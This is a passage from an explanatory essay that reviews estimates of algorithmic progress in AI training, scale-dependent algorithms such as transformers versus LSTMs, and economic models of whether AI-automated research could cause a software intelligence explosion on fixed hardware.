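where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The logarithm is natural. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of different sizes within a generation share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. They then used this k to calculate b for the other models, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. A rise of that size is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

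The estimated rate depends almost entirely on k. The first two generations of Llama give rates of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, a difference the paper could not explain. Including the uncertainty within each generation widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Estimating k from all models together lowers the rate to between 2.7× and 3.5×, but this attributes to compute some of the gains from algorithms that improved at the same time, much as in Whitfill's example. The paper also drew lines through models of similar capability, which produced rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

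#### Catching up with an existing capability

The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to *match* an existing model falls. It used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For each of a dozen capability levels, the author, Aaron Scher, drew a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low compute. The median slope was a 16× fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was 57×.

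The higher figure depends heavily on one level, where models released over seven months in 2025 gave a slope of about 30,000× a year. Without that level, the weighted average falls to about 25×. In the discussion of the post's forum version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic blamed the higher figure on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that had used a lot of compute inefficiently. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44× and the same median. The critic then withdrew that part of the objection.

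Scher and the critic disagreed less than they had thought. Scher expected algorithmic progress of 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The critic predicted that by September 2026 somebody would match a particular DeepSeek model with about 13 times less compute, with an 80% interval of roughly 4 to 63 times.

#### Estimates from 2026

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that algorithmic progress was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute. He said his estimate could easily change from day to day. His case for rapid progress rests partly on simpler comparisons, such as one between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The newer model used about the same training compute but did much better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

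Publications later in the year mostly combined or repeated earlier results. Genewein and colleagues cited the 6× figure in June, and *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gave a range of 3× to 60×. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated a weighted average of four estimates, about 2.5× a year. He gave half the weight to a study of the cost of running models and divided the rest among the 2024 language-model study, the 2022 image-recognition study and the retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. From those experiments he counted only the gains that were the same at every scale, about 1.09× a year. Without that estimate, his average would be about 3×.

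His range of 1.5× to 7.5× is narrower than most, partly because he used the smaller uncertainty interval from an early version of the 2024 study. With the later version's interval, the same calculation would give about 1.4× to 15×.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.8–6× (80%) |
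| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks AI agents can do | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–57× | 2–200× (80%, forecast of 20×) |
| Ho's guess, February 2026 | All training, including after pretraining | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
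| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates, training and running | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× (95%) |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is statistical noise, but the studies also measure different things.

One difference between estimates is the difficulty of the target. An easy target, such as AlexNet's accuracy, takes little compute to reach, so progress on it doesn't reflect methods that help mainly in large training runs. The evidence is too noisy to tell whether progress is faster on harder targets, as one might expect. In Scher's analysis the rate was 16× at the lowest capability level, 210× at a middle one and 6× near the top, with no steady trend in between. Ho and colleagues also found their fastest rates in the middle of their scale.

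A larger difference is between catching up and advancing the frontier. Once a company has built a capable model, others know that it can be done and may learn how. They can also train a smaller model on the larger one's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold reduction if only the smaller model's training is counted. But somebody had to train the teacher first, so producing this capability for the first time took 103% of the teacher's training compute.

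A forecast of when the *first* human-level AI will appear should therefore use the frontier rate. The catch-up rate shows how soon other developers could train their own. If the first system took 10^29 FLOP and the requirement then fell 16-fold each year, a training run the size of Grok 4's would be enough within two years. If the requirement fell 3-fold each year, it would take almost five years.

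Studies also disagree about whether better data counts as algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so Ho's rate of 10× a year implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods were about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. He finds it hard to believe that changes in network design could explain so much, since the two models have broadly similar designs. He attributes much of the gain to better data. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages, but they now select text carefully and generate a lot of it with other models. He also notes that some studies that tried to exclude models trained on such text still found rapid progress, so data may not account for the whole gap.

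If data is responsible, some of the gain that studies attribute to better algorithms comes from money and hardware rather than insight. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on tasks for reinforcement learning. Generating training text also takes compute that the figure for the final training run usually leaves out.

Post-training, the work done after pretraining, is the hardest part to measure because companies publish little about how much compute it uses. The 2024 study excluded it, and later studies capture it only partly, though much recent progress may have come from it. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models gave a gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics tests, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this to the gain from the transformer. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training but didn't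 explain how it was calculated.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison further, since a model that needs less training compute but ten times more inference compute has moved some of the computation to inference instead of eliminating it. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train their models to do well on them, or if test questions leak into the training data.

Efficiency in training a model and efficiency in running it are separate quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three similar estimates. The 2024 study estimated that the compute needed for training halves every eight months, Amodei guessed a gain of about 4× a year, and a study of prices found that algorithms made models about 3× cheaper to run each year. Because the last estimate is about running models rather than training them, the agreement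 among the three is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Tadepalli notes that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the test and the score. Better chips, competition and the heavier training of small models account for part of that fall. To isolate algorithmic progress, the study of prices excluded models that only their owners can sell and divided out a 1.3× yearly gain from hardware. The remaining, algorithmic gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. This figure is more relevant to how many copies of a human-level AI a given data centre could run, while training efficiency matters more for when the first one appears.

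### Advances that no amount of compute could match

A compute-equivalent gain exists only if the old method could reach the new method's score with enough compute. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and reached a loss of 1.974. Under the corrected scaling law from 2022, even an infinitely large model of that kind, trained on the same text, would get no lower than about 1.892, because the term for limited data would remain. If a new method learned more from that text and reached 1.886, the old method could not match it on the same text with any amount of compute, so the gain would be infinite or, more sensibly, undefined.

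Studies usually compare an old method with a new one on a target both can reach, or they extend the old method's trend beyond anything that anyone has tried. Measuring how far algorithms have improved since 2012 would ideally involve testing a 2012 method with today's compute. Nobody has run that experiment, so the answer depends on extrapolation. Multiplying gains from different targets is also risky. If the compute needed for translation falls tenfold one year and the compute needed for programming falls tenfold the next, those gains do not add up to a hundredfold reduction for either task.

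This limitation directly affects forecasts of human-level AI, because if present systems lack an essential ability, the rate at which their compute requirements fall is little help in predicting when someone will develop it. The measured rate could stay at 3× a year for a decade without anyone developing that ability, or a single discovery could provide it in a year when the measured rate was ordinary.

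Reasoning models are a mild example of how a new method can depart from a trend. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before these models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Their statistical test put the start of faster growth in April 2024, after which capability rose about twice as quickly. That was several months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. The test also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

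## Whether an algorithm's benefit depends on how much computation is used

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method gives the same gain at every scale of computation, so they cannot show how much of that progress would continue if computing power stopped growing.

### Gains that change with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT replace the single number with a function, f(C). If training a model with an old method takes compute C, the new method needs only C/f(C) to produce an equally good model. For a scale-dependent method, f(C) changes with C.

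In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a mixture-of-experts example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design splits a network into many parts and uses only a few for each token.

| Compute with the old method (C) | Compute with the new method | Gain, f(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 4 |

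A laboratory that tested this method only at 10^20 FLOP would find a 10% gain and might not adopt it. If developers adopted it anyway and then increased their runs to 10^25 FLOP, the measured gain would rise from a factor of 1.1 to 4 without any new invention.

Scaling laws show how an algorithm's benefit can depend on compute. The reducible part of the loss usually falls as a power of compute, a × C^(−α). A new method that lowers a but leaves the exponent α alone gives the same proportional reduction in loss at every scale. If the method raises α instead, each increase in compute reduces the loss by a larger proportion, so the method's advantage grows with scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), which shares some authors with the MIT study, treats a higher exponent as equivalent to faster growth in compute.

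The benefit of filtering the training text may shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper claiming that filtering helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

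| Newer choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer's calculation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the weights | SGD, a simpler procedure | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

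They then reverted four components together to make a "retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which many language models used before 2017. The gain predicted from the separate improvements was 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Both figures include a roughly sixfold gain from the LSTM to the retro transformer, so the shortfall comes almost entirely from the later improvements.

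The paper suggests an explanation by analogy with cars. A modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T might run worse than a Model T did, because its other parts don't suit that engine. Similarly, removing one component from a modern network can exaggerate how much that component contributed to progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, because using individual training runs instead of fitted trends changes one measured gain from 1.33× to 2.7× and another from 7.9× to 5.9×.

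These gains are far smaller than the 22,000-fold saving that the 2024 language-model study estimated. Even including rough published estimates for mixture of experts (2×), better data (3×) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6×), the total for small models is only about 76×.

### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. It updates that memory at each step, keeping some information and discarding the rest, so it can use only what the memory still holds from earlier in the text. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to refer directly to any earlier token in the passage. During training, it can also process all the tokens in a passage at once.

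To find out whether the transformer's advantage depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss to allow for the unpredictability of text, then fitted a power law relating the remaining, reducible loss to compute, using the best results for each kind of network. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. At those rates, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for a transformer.

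Both figures are far above the factor of roughly 100 in the 2022 scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154 for transformers, but they used different text from the MIT experiments and divided it into tokens differently. A study that used the same tokens as the MIT experiments found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106.

The transformer's advantage grew even within this narrow range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted exponents imply that this advantage grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77×.

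The improvements made after 2017 hardly changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so the paper treats these improvements as equally useful at every scale. That is a reasonable approximation, but with these exponents a millionfold increase in compute would still nearly double the modern transformer's advantage. Replacing AdamW with SGD also made little difference to the exponent.

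### Balancing model size and text

The paper's other scale-dependent improvement is Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. An earlier rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, put most additional compute into larger models. Given 1,000 times the compute, a developer who followed it would train a model about 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text. Under Chinchilla's rule, both the model and the text would be roughly 30 times as large.

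For this comparison, the researchers used the 2022 scaling law to calculate the loss under each rule, without training new models. Their formula gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a 3.4× gain at 10^22 and a gain of about 46× at 10^25. The largest figure is doubtful because the formula uses the 2022 law's original constants, which later work corrected. It is also unclear how many developers ever followed the 2020 rule.

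The two rules agree at about the scale of the 2020 experiments and diverge on larger runs. Much of this "progress" therefore consists of correcting a mistake that would have wasted more computation as runs grew.

### Accounting for the progress since 2012

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
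|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements treated as equal at every scale, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares are calculated from their logarithms, which can be added. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same group's summary of an earlier version of the paper, gave 91% at 2025 compute levels.

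A gain of 3,360× over 11 years is about 2.1× a year, compared with 2.8× in the 2024 study. The remaining 6.5-fold difference could come from better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20×, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years if chip performance doubles every two years.

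The share due to scale-dependent changes may be even higher than 88%. The MIT group assumed a 2× gain from mixture of experts at any scale, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain increases with compute.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments covered runs of around 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, so the 352× figure depends on the trends continuing for another five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is changed by 25% up or down, while the loss at 10^16 FLOP is kept at its measured value, the total gain changes from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. Holding the other constant in the LSTM formula fixed instead gives a range of 17× to 2.16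 million×, but that test is harsher than necessary because it also changes the losses predicted for the runs the researchers measured.

The LSTM exponent is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent and narrow its gap with the transformer. The paper cites SGD as a precedent. Researchers long considered it much worse than AdamW for training transformers, until a later study found settings that made it nearly as good.

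Earlier studies disagree. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs did, while several other studies found that changing the network design or optimiser barely altered the exponent. There is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale among small models, but any estimate of that advantage in a frontier model is a rough guess.

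Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. In a 2025 preprint (Sanderson et al.), they divided improvements into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of compute. They classified many by which models used them. Layer normalisation, for example, appears in both small and large models, so they counted it as useful at any scale. They put the transformer's gain at 10× to 50× on large runs, and Josephson guessed that methods needing a lot of compute had supplied about 99% of all gains so far.

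Their own experiments add little support for that guess. They tested only one method from the compute-dependent group, multi-query attention, and it made no difference to training efficiency in their small model. A commenter on Josephson's article objected that one such test, with unclear results, could not establish a general pattern. Multi-query attention is also a poor test case because its main benefit is saving memory, which a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure.

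These experiments covered only pretraining, but Forethought thinks the benefit of reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving at a lower level than large ones. But nobody has published a clean measurement of how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale.

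### Progress without discoveries

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the old method used for comparison. Suppose developers discover no new algorithms but train the same design, a transformer with mixture of experts, on more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to a transformer without mixture of experts, it would stay at 2×, so the measured rate of progress would be zero.

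A forecaster can therefore count the same improvement twice. Transformers gain more from added compute than older methods do, and their scaling law already includes this advantage. A forecaster who uses that law to predict the benefit of larger training runs, then adds algorithmic progress at a rate measured against older methods, counts part of the advantage again.

The mistake becomes serious if hardware growth slows. Based on the fitted exponents, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by a factor of 1.9 a year when training compute grows 5 times a year. If compute grew 2.5 times a year, the factor would be 1.4, and at 1.3 times a year, only 1.1. A forecast with slower hardware growth but algorithmic progress at its historical rate would therefore be too optimistic.

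Suppose algorithmic progress has been 3× a year, with a factor of 1.5 coming from larger training runs and a factor of 2 from discoveries. Over ten years, 3× a year compounds to a gain of about 59,000×, and 2× a year to about 1,000×. Forethought made a similar comparison using figures from the earlier version of the MIT paper. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the transformer, so it may not continue without another discovery of that size.

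A halt in hardware growth could also make discoveries harder. A method that helps only on large runs looks unpromising in small experiments, and some methods might make small models worse. Larger machines make such methods easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, a badly built one today would still beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

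According to Josephson, Davidson had earlier replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That is far more compute than researchers had a few years ago, so continued progress is little evidence of what would happen if experiments stopped growing.

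### Would researchers find different methods on fixed hardware?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple equations for an AI system's capability. In the usual model, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the paper's extreme alternative, capability equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

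Suppose A and T are both 10. Both equations give a capability of 100. If researchers improve A to 1,000 without adding compute, the usual model gives 10,000, while the alternative still gives 100. The better algorithms would have no effect until T increased.

They write that the MIT results show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong, which seems too strong for experiments on models of at most 29 million parameters. But they also offer a reason why the past may be a poor guide to a world with fixed hardware. The growth in computing power may itself have led researchers to find methods that work best on large machines. An inventor could neither use nor test a method that needs a machine nobody has. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for better ways to use the machines they had. Economists call this directed technical change.

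Selection bias weakens the evidence from small models. The MIT group tested improvements that appear in modern transformers, and developers chose most of those because they worked in large models. A method that was excellent at 10^16 FLOP but useless at 10^25 would probably have fallen out of use and so be missing from the group's list. Progress at small scale may have been slow partly because few people were trying to improve small runs.

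Cunningham and colleagues state that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This figure supports the idea that progress is faster towards a modest target, but they don't explain how they separated the effect of algorithms from that of faster chips, so it needs checking.

DeepSeek-V3 may be an example of how developers respond when hardware is scarce. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. According to Josephson, the model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's engineers used mixture of experts, less precise arithmetic and a more efficient form of attention. These choices fit the idea that scarcity redirects research, but Josephson points out that the most important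 of these methods work best at large scale. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, but still far more than any laboratory had a decade earlier.

### Measuring over short intervals

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent algorithms weaken the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves quickly on fixed hardware. But he thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their progress over short periods. In another hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

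The company could estimate how much compute its 2025 algorithms would need to match the new model. If they would need 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3×, which includes some benefit from the larger run. To remove that benefit, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

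Measured in doublings, the gain falls from 1.7 to 1.3, or by about a quarter. This correction is much smaller than the one for an LSTM compared with a transformer at 2023 levels of compute, because the runs grew only threefold between the two measurements. The correction would be even smaller for a company that compared its methods every three months. If compute grew threefold a year, it would grow only about 1.3-fold between comparisons.

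This argument applies better to companies' private measurements than to public estimates, many of which compare methods several years apart. It also corrects only for hardware growth between a method's discovery and its measurement. Even a company that measured its progress every week would be using more computing power to find new methods than it had the year before, and it could not tell from its figures whether it would have found equally good methods without the increase.

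Davidson acknowledges that his premise about how companies measure progress is a guess, and he asks them to publish the relevant data. Companies could start by training each year's new algorithms with both the previous year's compute and the current year's, and reporting both results. Repeating this for several years would show how much of the reported progress comes from larger runs, but only a real pause in hardware growth could test whether researchers would turn to different methods.

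## Whether algorithms could keep improving if hardware stood still

Researchers improve an algorithm by thinking of a change, training models with and without it, and keeping the change if it helps. This takes labour, from people or from AI systems that do part of their work, and compute for experiments. Both would still be available if hardware stood still. A fixed set of chips supplies the same number of FLOP every year, so only the growth in compute would stop.

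Researchers would still have a lot of computing power if hardware stood still. The Colossus 2 data centre could do about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at a third of its maximum speed, enough to train GPT-3 about 50,000 times but Grok 4 only 30 times. Fixed hardware would therefore leave plenty of computing power for small experiments but very little for experiments close to the size of the largest models, so its effect on algorithmic progress would depend on which kind researchers need.

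### Ideas and the machines to test them

Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's reasoning, noticed in Grace's 2013 review that algorithms in very different fields had improved at roughly the pace of hardware, or a little more slowly. Such similar rates would be odd if the two were unrelated. Hanson thought hardware growth probably drives algorithmic progress, because faster machines let researchers try methods that used to be impractical. On that view, algorithms would keep improving for a while after hardware stopped improving, until researchers had used up the ideas that existing machines could test.

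The pattern also fits other explanations. The number of programmers and the money spent on computing grew over the same decades, and either could have driven progress in both hardware and algorithms. AI research has never grown for a long period while its hardware stood still, so nobody can separate these causes by looking at past trends alone.

A single important invention can show whether hardware was holding researchers back. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) relays an argument from the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Before the 2017 paper, many researchers already knew that attention could make training more parallel and carry information across long texts. On this account, the transformer was delayed because nobody had put these ideas together.

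The MIT experiments with small models give this some support. In runs of around 10^16 FLOP, a transformer close to the 2017 design needed about a sixth of the compute that an LSTM needed. A good graphics card in 2015 had a top speed of around 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and even at a fifth of that speed it could have finished such a run in a few hours. So 2015 hardware was probably fast enough to show the transformer's advantage, although the MIT experiments benefited from training settings that others had spent years working out.

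But two years is a short delay. A personal computer of the mid-1990s, doing perhaps 10^8 FLOP/s, would have needed about three years for the same run. The decade in which researchers could discover the transformer seems to have depended on hardware, and the exact year on luck and effort. The example suggests that new algorithms don't depend on each new generation of chips, but it doesn't show that researchers would keep finding them for ten years without any new chips.

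Patel expects AI systems to find many of the ideas that people have overlooked. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems have recently solved hard, well-defined problems by working persistently and connecting ideas from distant fields. Ord objects that there is very little evidence these systems can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters much less in AI development, because companies want recipes that work and care little about theory.

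One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a training method requires training a model with it. If the method's benefit depends on scale, that model may need to be large. An AI system that came up with a thousand promising changes a day would soon have more ideas than its owner had the computing power to test.

### Returns to research effort

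If AI systems took over AI research and kept improving their own algorithms on fixed hardware, progress would speed up or slow down depending on how quickly good ideas became harder to find. The usual measure is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time the total research input to date doubles.

A simple model shows why progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Assume that hardware is fixed, that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. For efficiency to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1.2, that factor is 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. There are also twice as many researchers, so each doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long as the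 last. If r is 0.7, the factor is 2.69, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of efficiency | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second doubling | 10.7 months | 16.2 months |
| Third doubling | 9.5 months | 21.7 months |
| Total time for an eightfold gain | 32 months | 50 months |

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, progress accelerates on fixed hardware, which is the software intelligence explosion that Forethought described. With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after about nine years. No real algorithm can be infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall as algorithms approach the best possible efficiency.

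If r is below 1, progress slows but does not stop. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of 12 months, efficiency would still double five times in ten years, a 32-fold gain. If a huge AI workforce instead achieved the first doubling in three months, the same r would give about nine doublings in ten years, or roughly a 500-fold gain. By 2036, a fast start with r below 1 could therefore produce more progress than a slow start with r slightly above 1.

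#### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency and research input have doubled in the past. The estimate depends on what counts as input. Suppose efficiency doubles every eight months and cumulative work by human researchers doubles every 12. Then r is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. But the compute used in experiments has usually grown faster than the number of researchers. If it doubles every six months, and labour and compute each count for half, total input doubles every eight months and r is only 1. Scale-dependent gains also bias estimates upwards, because they include progress that came from larger training runs rather than from research.

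Davidson and his Forethought colleague Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), put r at 1.2 when AI fully automates AI research, as a central estimate within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They assumed that r would fall as algorithms neared their limits. Their simulations gave about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

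These percentages summarise judgements about several uncertain inputs, and the range for r covers the values in both columns of the table above and extends past them at each end. A central value of 1.2 slightly favours acceleration, but it is close enough to 1 that a modest change in how one counts experimental compute would reverse the conclusion.

#### Naam's objections

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, made two objections in 2014 that amount to arguments for a low r. One is that Intel was already a self-improving system with more than human abilities, yet it produced steady growth in computing power rather than an explosion. The company used tens of thousands of people and the best available computers to design better chips, then used those chips to design the next ones.

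Intel's history is good evidence about partial automation, which is the situation AI companies are in now, but weak evidence about full automation. Better chips improved the tools Intel's engineers used but did not double the number of engineers, whereas in the model above, every gain in efficiency enlarges the whole research workforce.

Naam also objects, in *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, that the difficulty of designing a better mind probably grows faster than the designer's intelligence. Suppose a mind twice as capable is four times as hard to design. A designer twice as capable then takes twice as long over the next step, so each generation takes longer than the last. This is the same as setting r to 0.5, since doubling efficiency would need four times the cumulative research. The logic is sound, but the factor of four is an assumption, and the real number is disputed.

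### Whether labour can replace compute

The model with three doublings had researchers as its only input. If research also needs compute for experiments, an enormous AI workforce on fixed hardware might spend most of its time waiting for results. Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the price of compute relative to labour rises by 1%, companies use σ% less compute per worker. Compute and labour are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

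The difference becomes very large when only one input grows. The table shows how much faster research would go on fixed hardware, using a standard formula for combining inputs, with labour and compute weighted equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35× | no limit |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
| 0.67 | 3.3× | 4× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
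| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If σ is 0.5, having a hundred times as many researchers doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and having a million times as many could do no better. A feedback loop that started with r above 1 would slow down as it approached this limit.

Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They estimated each company's staff, wages, research compute and compute prices, then looked at how the mix of labour and compute changed with relative prices, in two ways that gave opposite answers.

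The baseline estimate counts research compute in the ordinary way. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies responded by using far more of it per researcher. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, labour and compute are good substitutes, so AI researchers could keep up rapid progress on fixed hardware.

The other version assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper. Yet companies did not switch from experiments to researchers, as they would have if researchers could easily replace experiments. The estimate was about −0.1, which is effectively zero. In that case, extra researchers are useless without extra compute, and a software intelligence explosion could not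 start.

The data are not enough to tell which version is right. They cover only four companies, and many of the staff and compute figures are outside estimates. They also describe human researchers in a period when labour and compute were both growing. Using σ to predict the effects of a real freeze would mean applying it to conditions that no company has experienced.

#### Davidson's reply

Davidson had answered the general objection a few months earlier. Low values of σ usually come from studies of labour and machinery in ordinary industries, and he doubted that they apply to a workforce millions of times larger and more capable than the one studied. A good researcher gets more out of each experiment by choosing it well, finding bugs before it starts and stopping it early if it is failing. AI researchers could also look for improvements that need little compute if those that need a lot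 became too slow.

He also pointed out that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, which is the strongest argument that an explosion is still possible. If labour and compute each count for half of research input, doubling the AI workforce raises the input only 1.4-fold, so r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. But if doubling efficiency also lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both halves of the input double, and r again has to be only above 1.

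Whether algorithms could keep improving on fixed hardware depends on what makes an experiment useful. If researchers need to train a model of some fixed ability, each gain in efficiency lets them do so with fewer chips. If they need to test a method at the largest scale anyone uses, better algorithms don't reduce the computing power required, because developers would use the gain to train a better model with the same number of FLOP. Colossus 2 could complete 30 runs the size of Grok 4's in a year, however good the algorithms. These two cases are close to the two specifications in Whitfill and Wu's paper, and the evidence on scale-dependent methods gives some reason to take the second, more pessimistic one seriously.

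### METR's assessment of Anthropic

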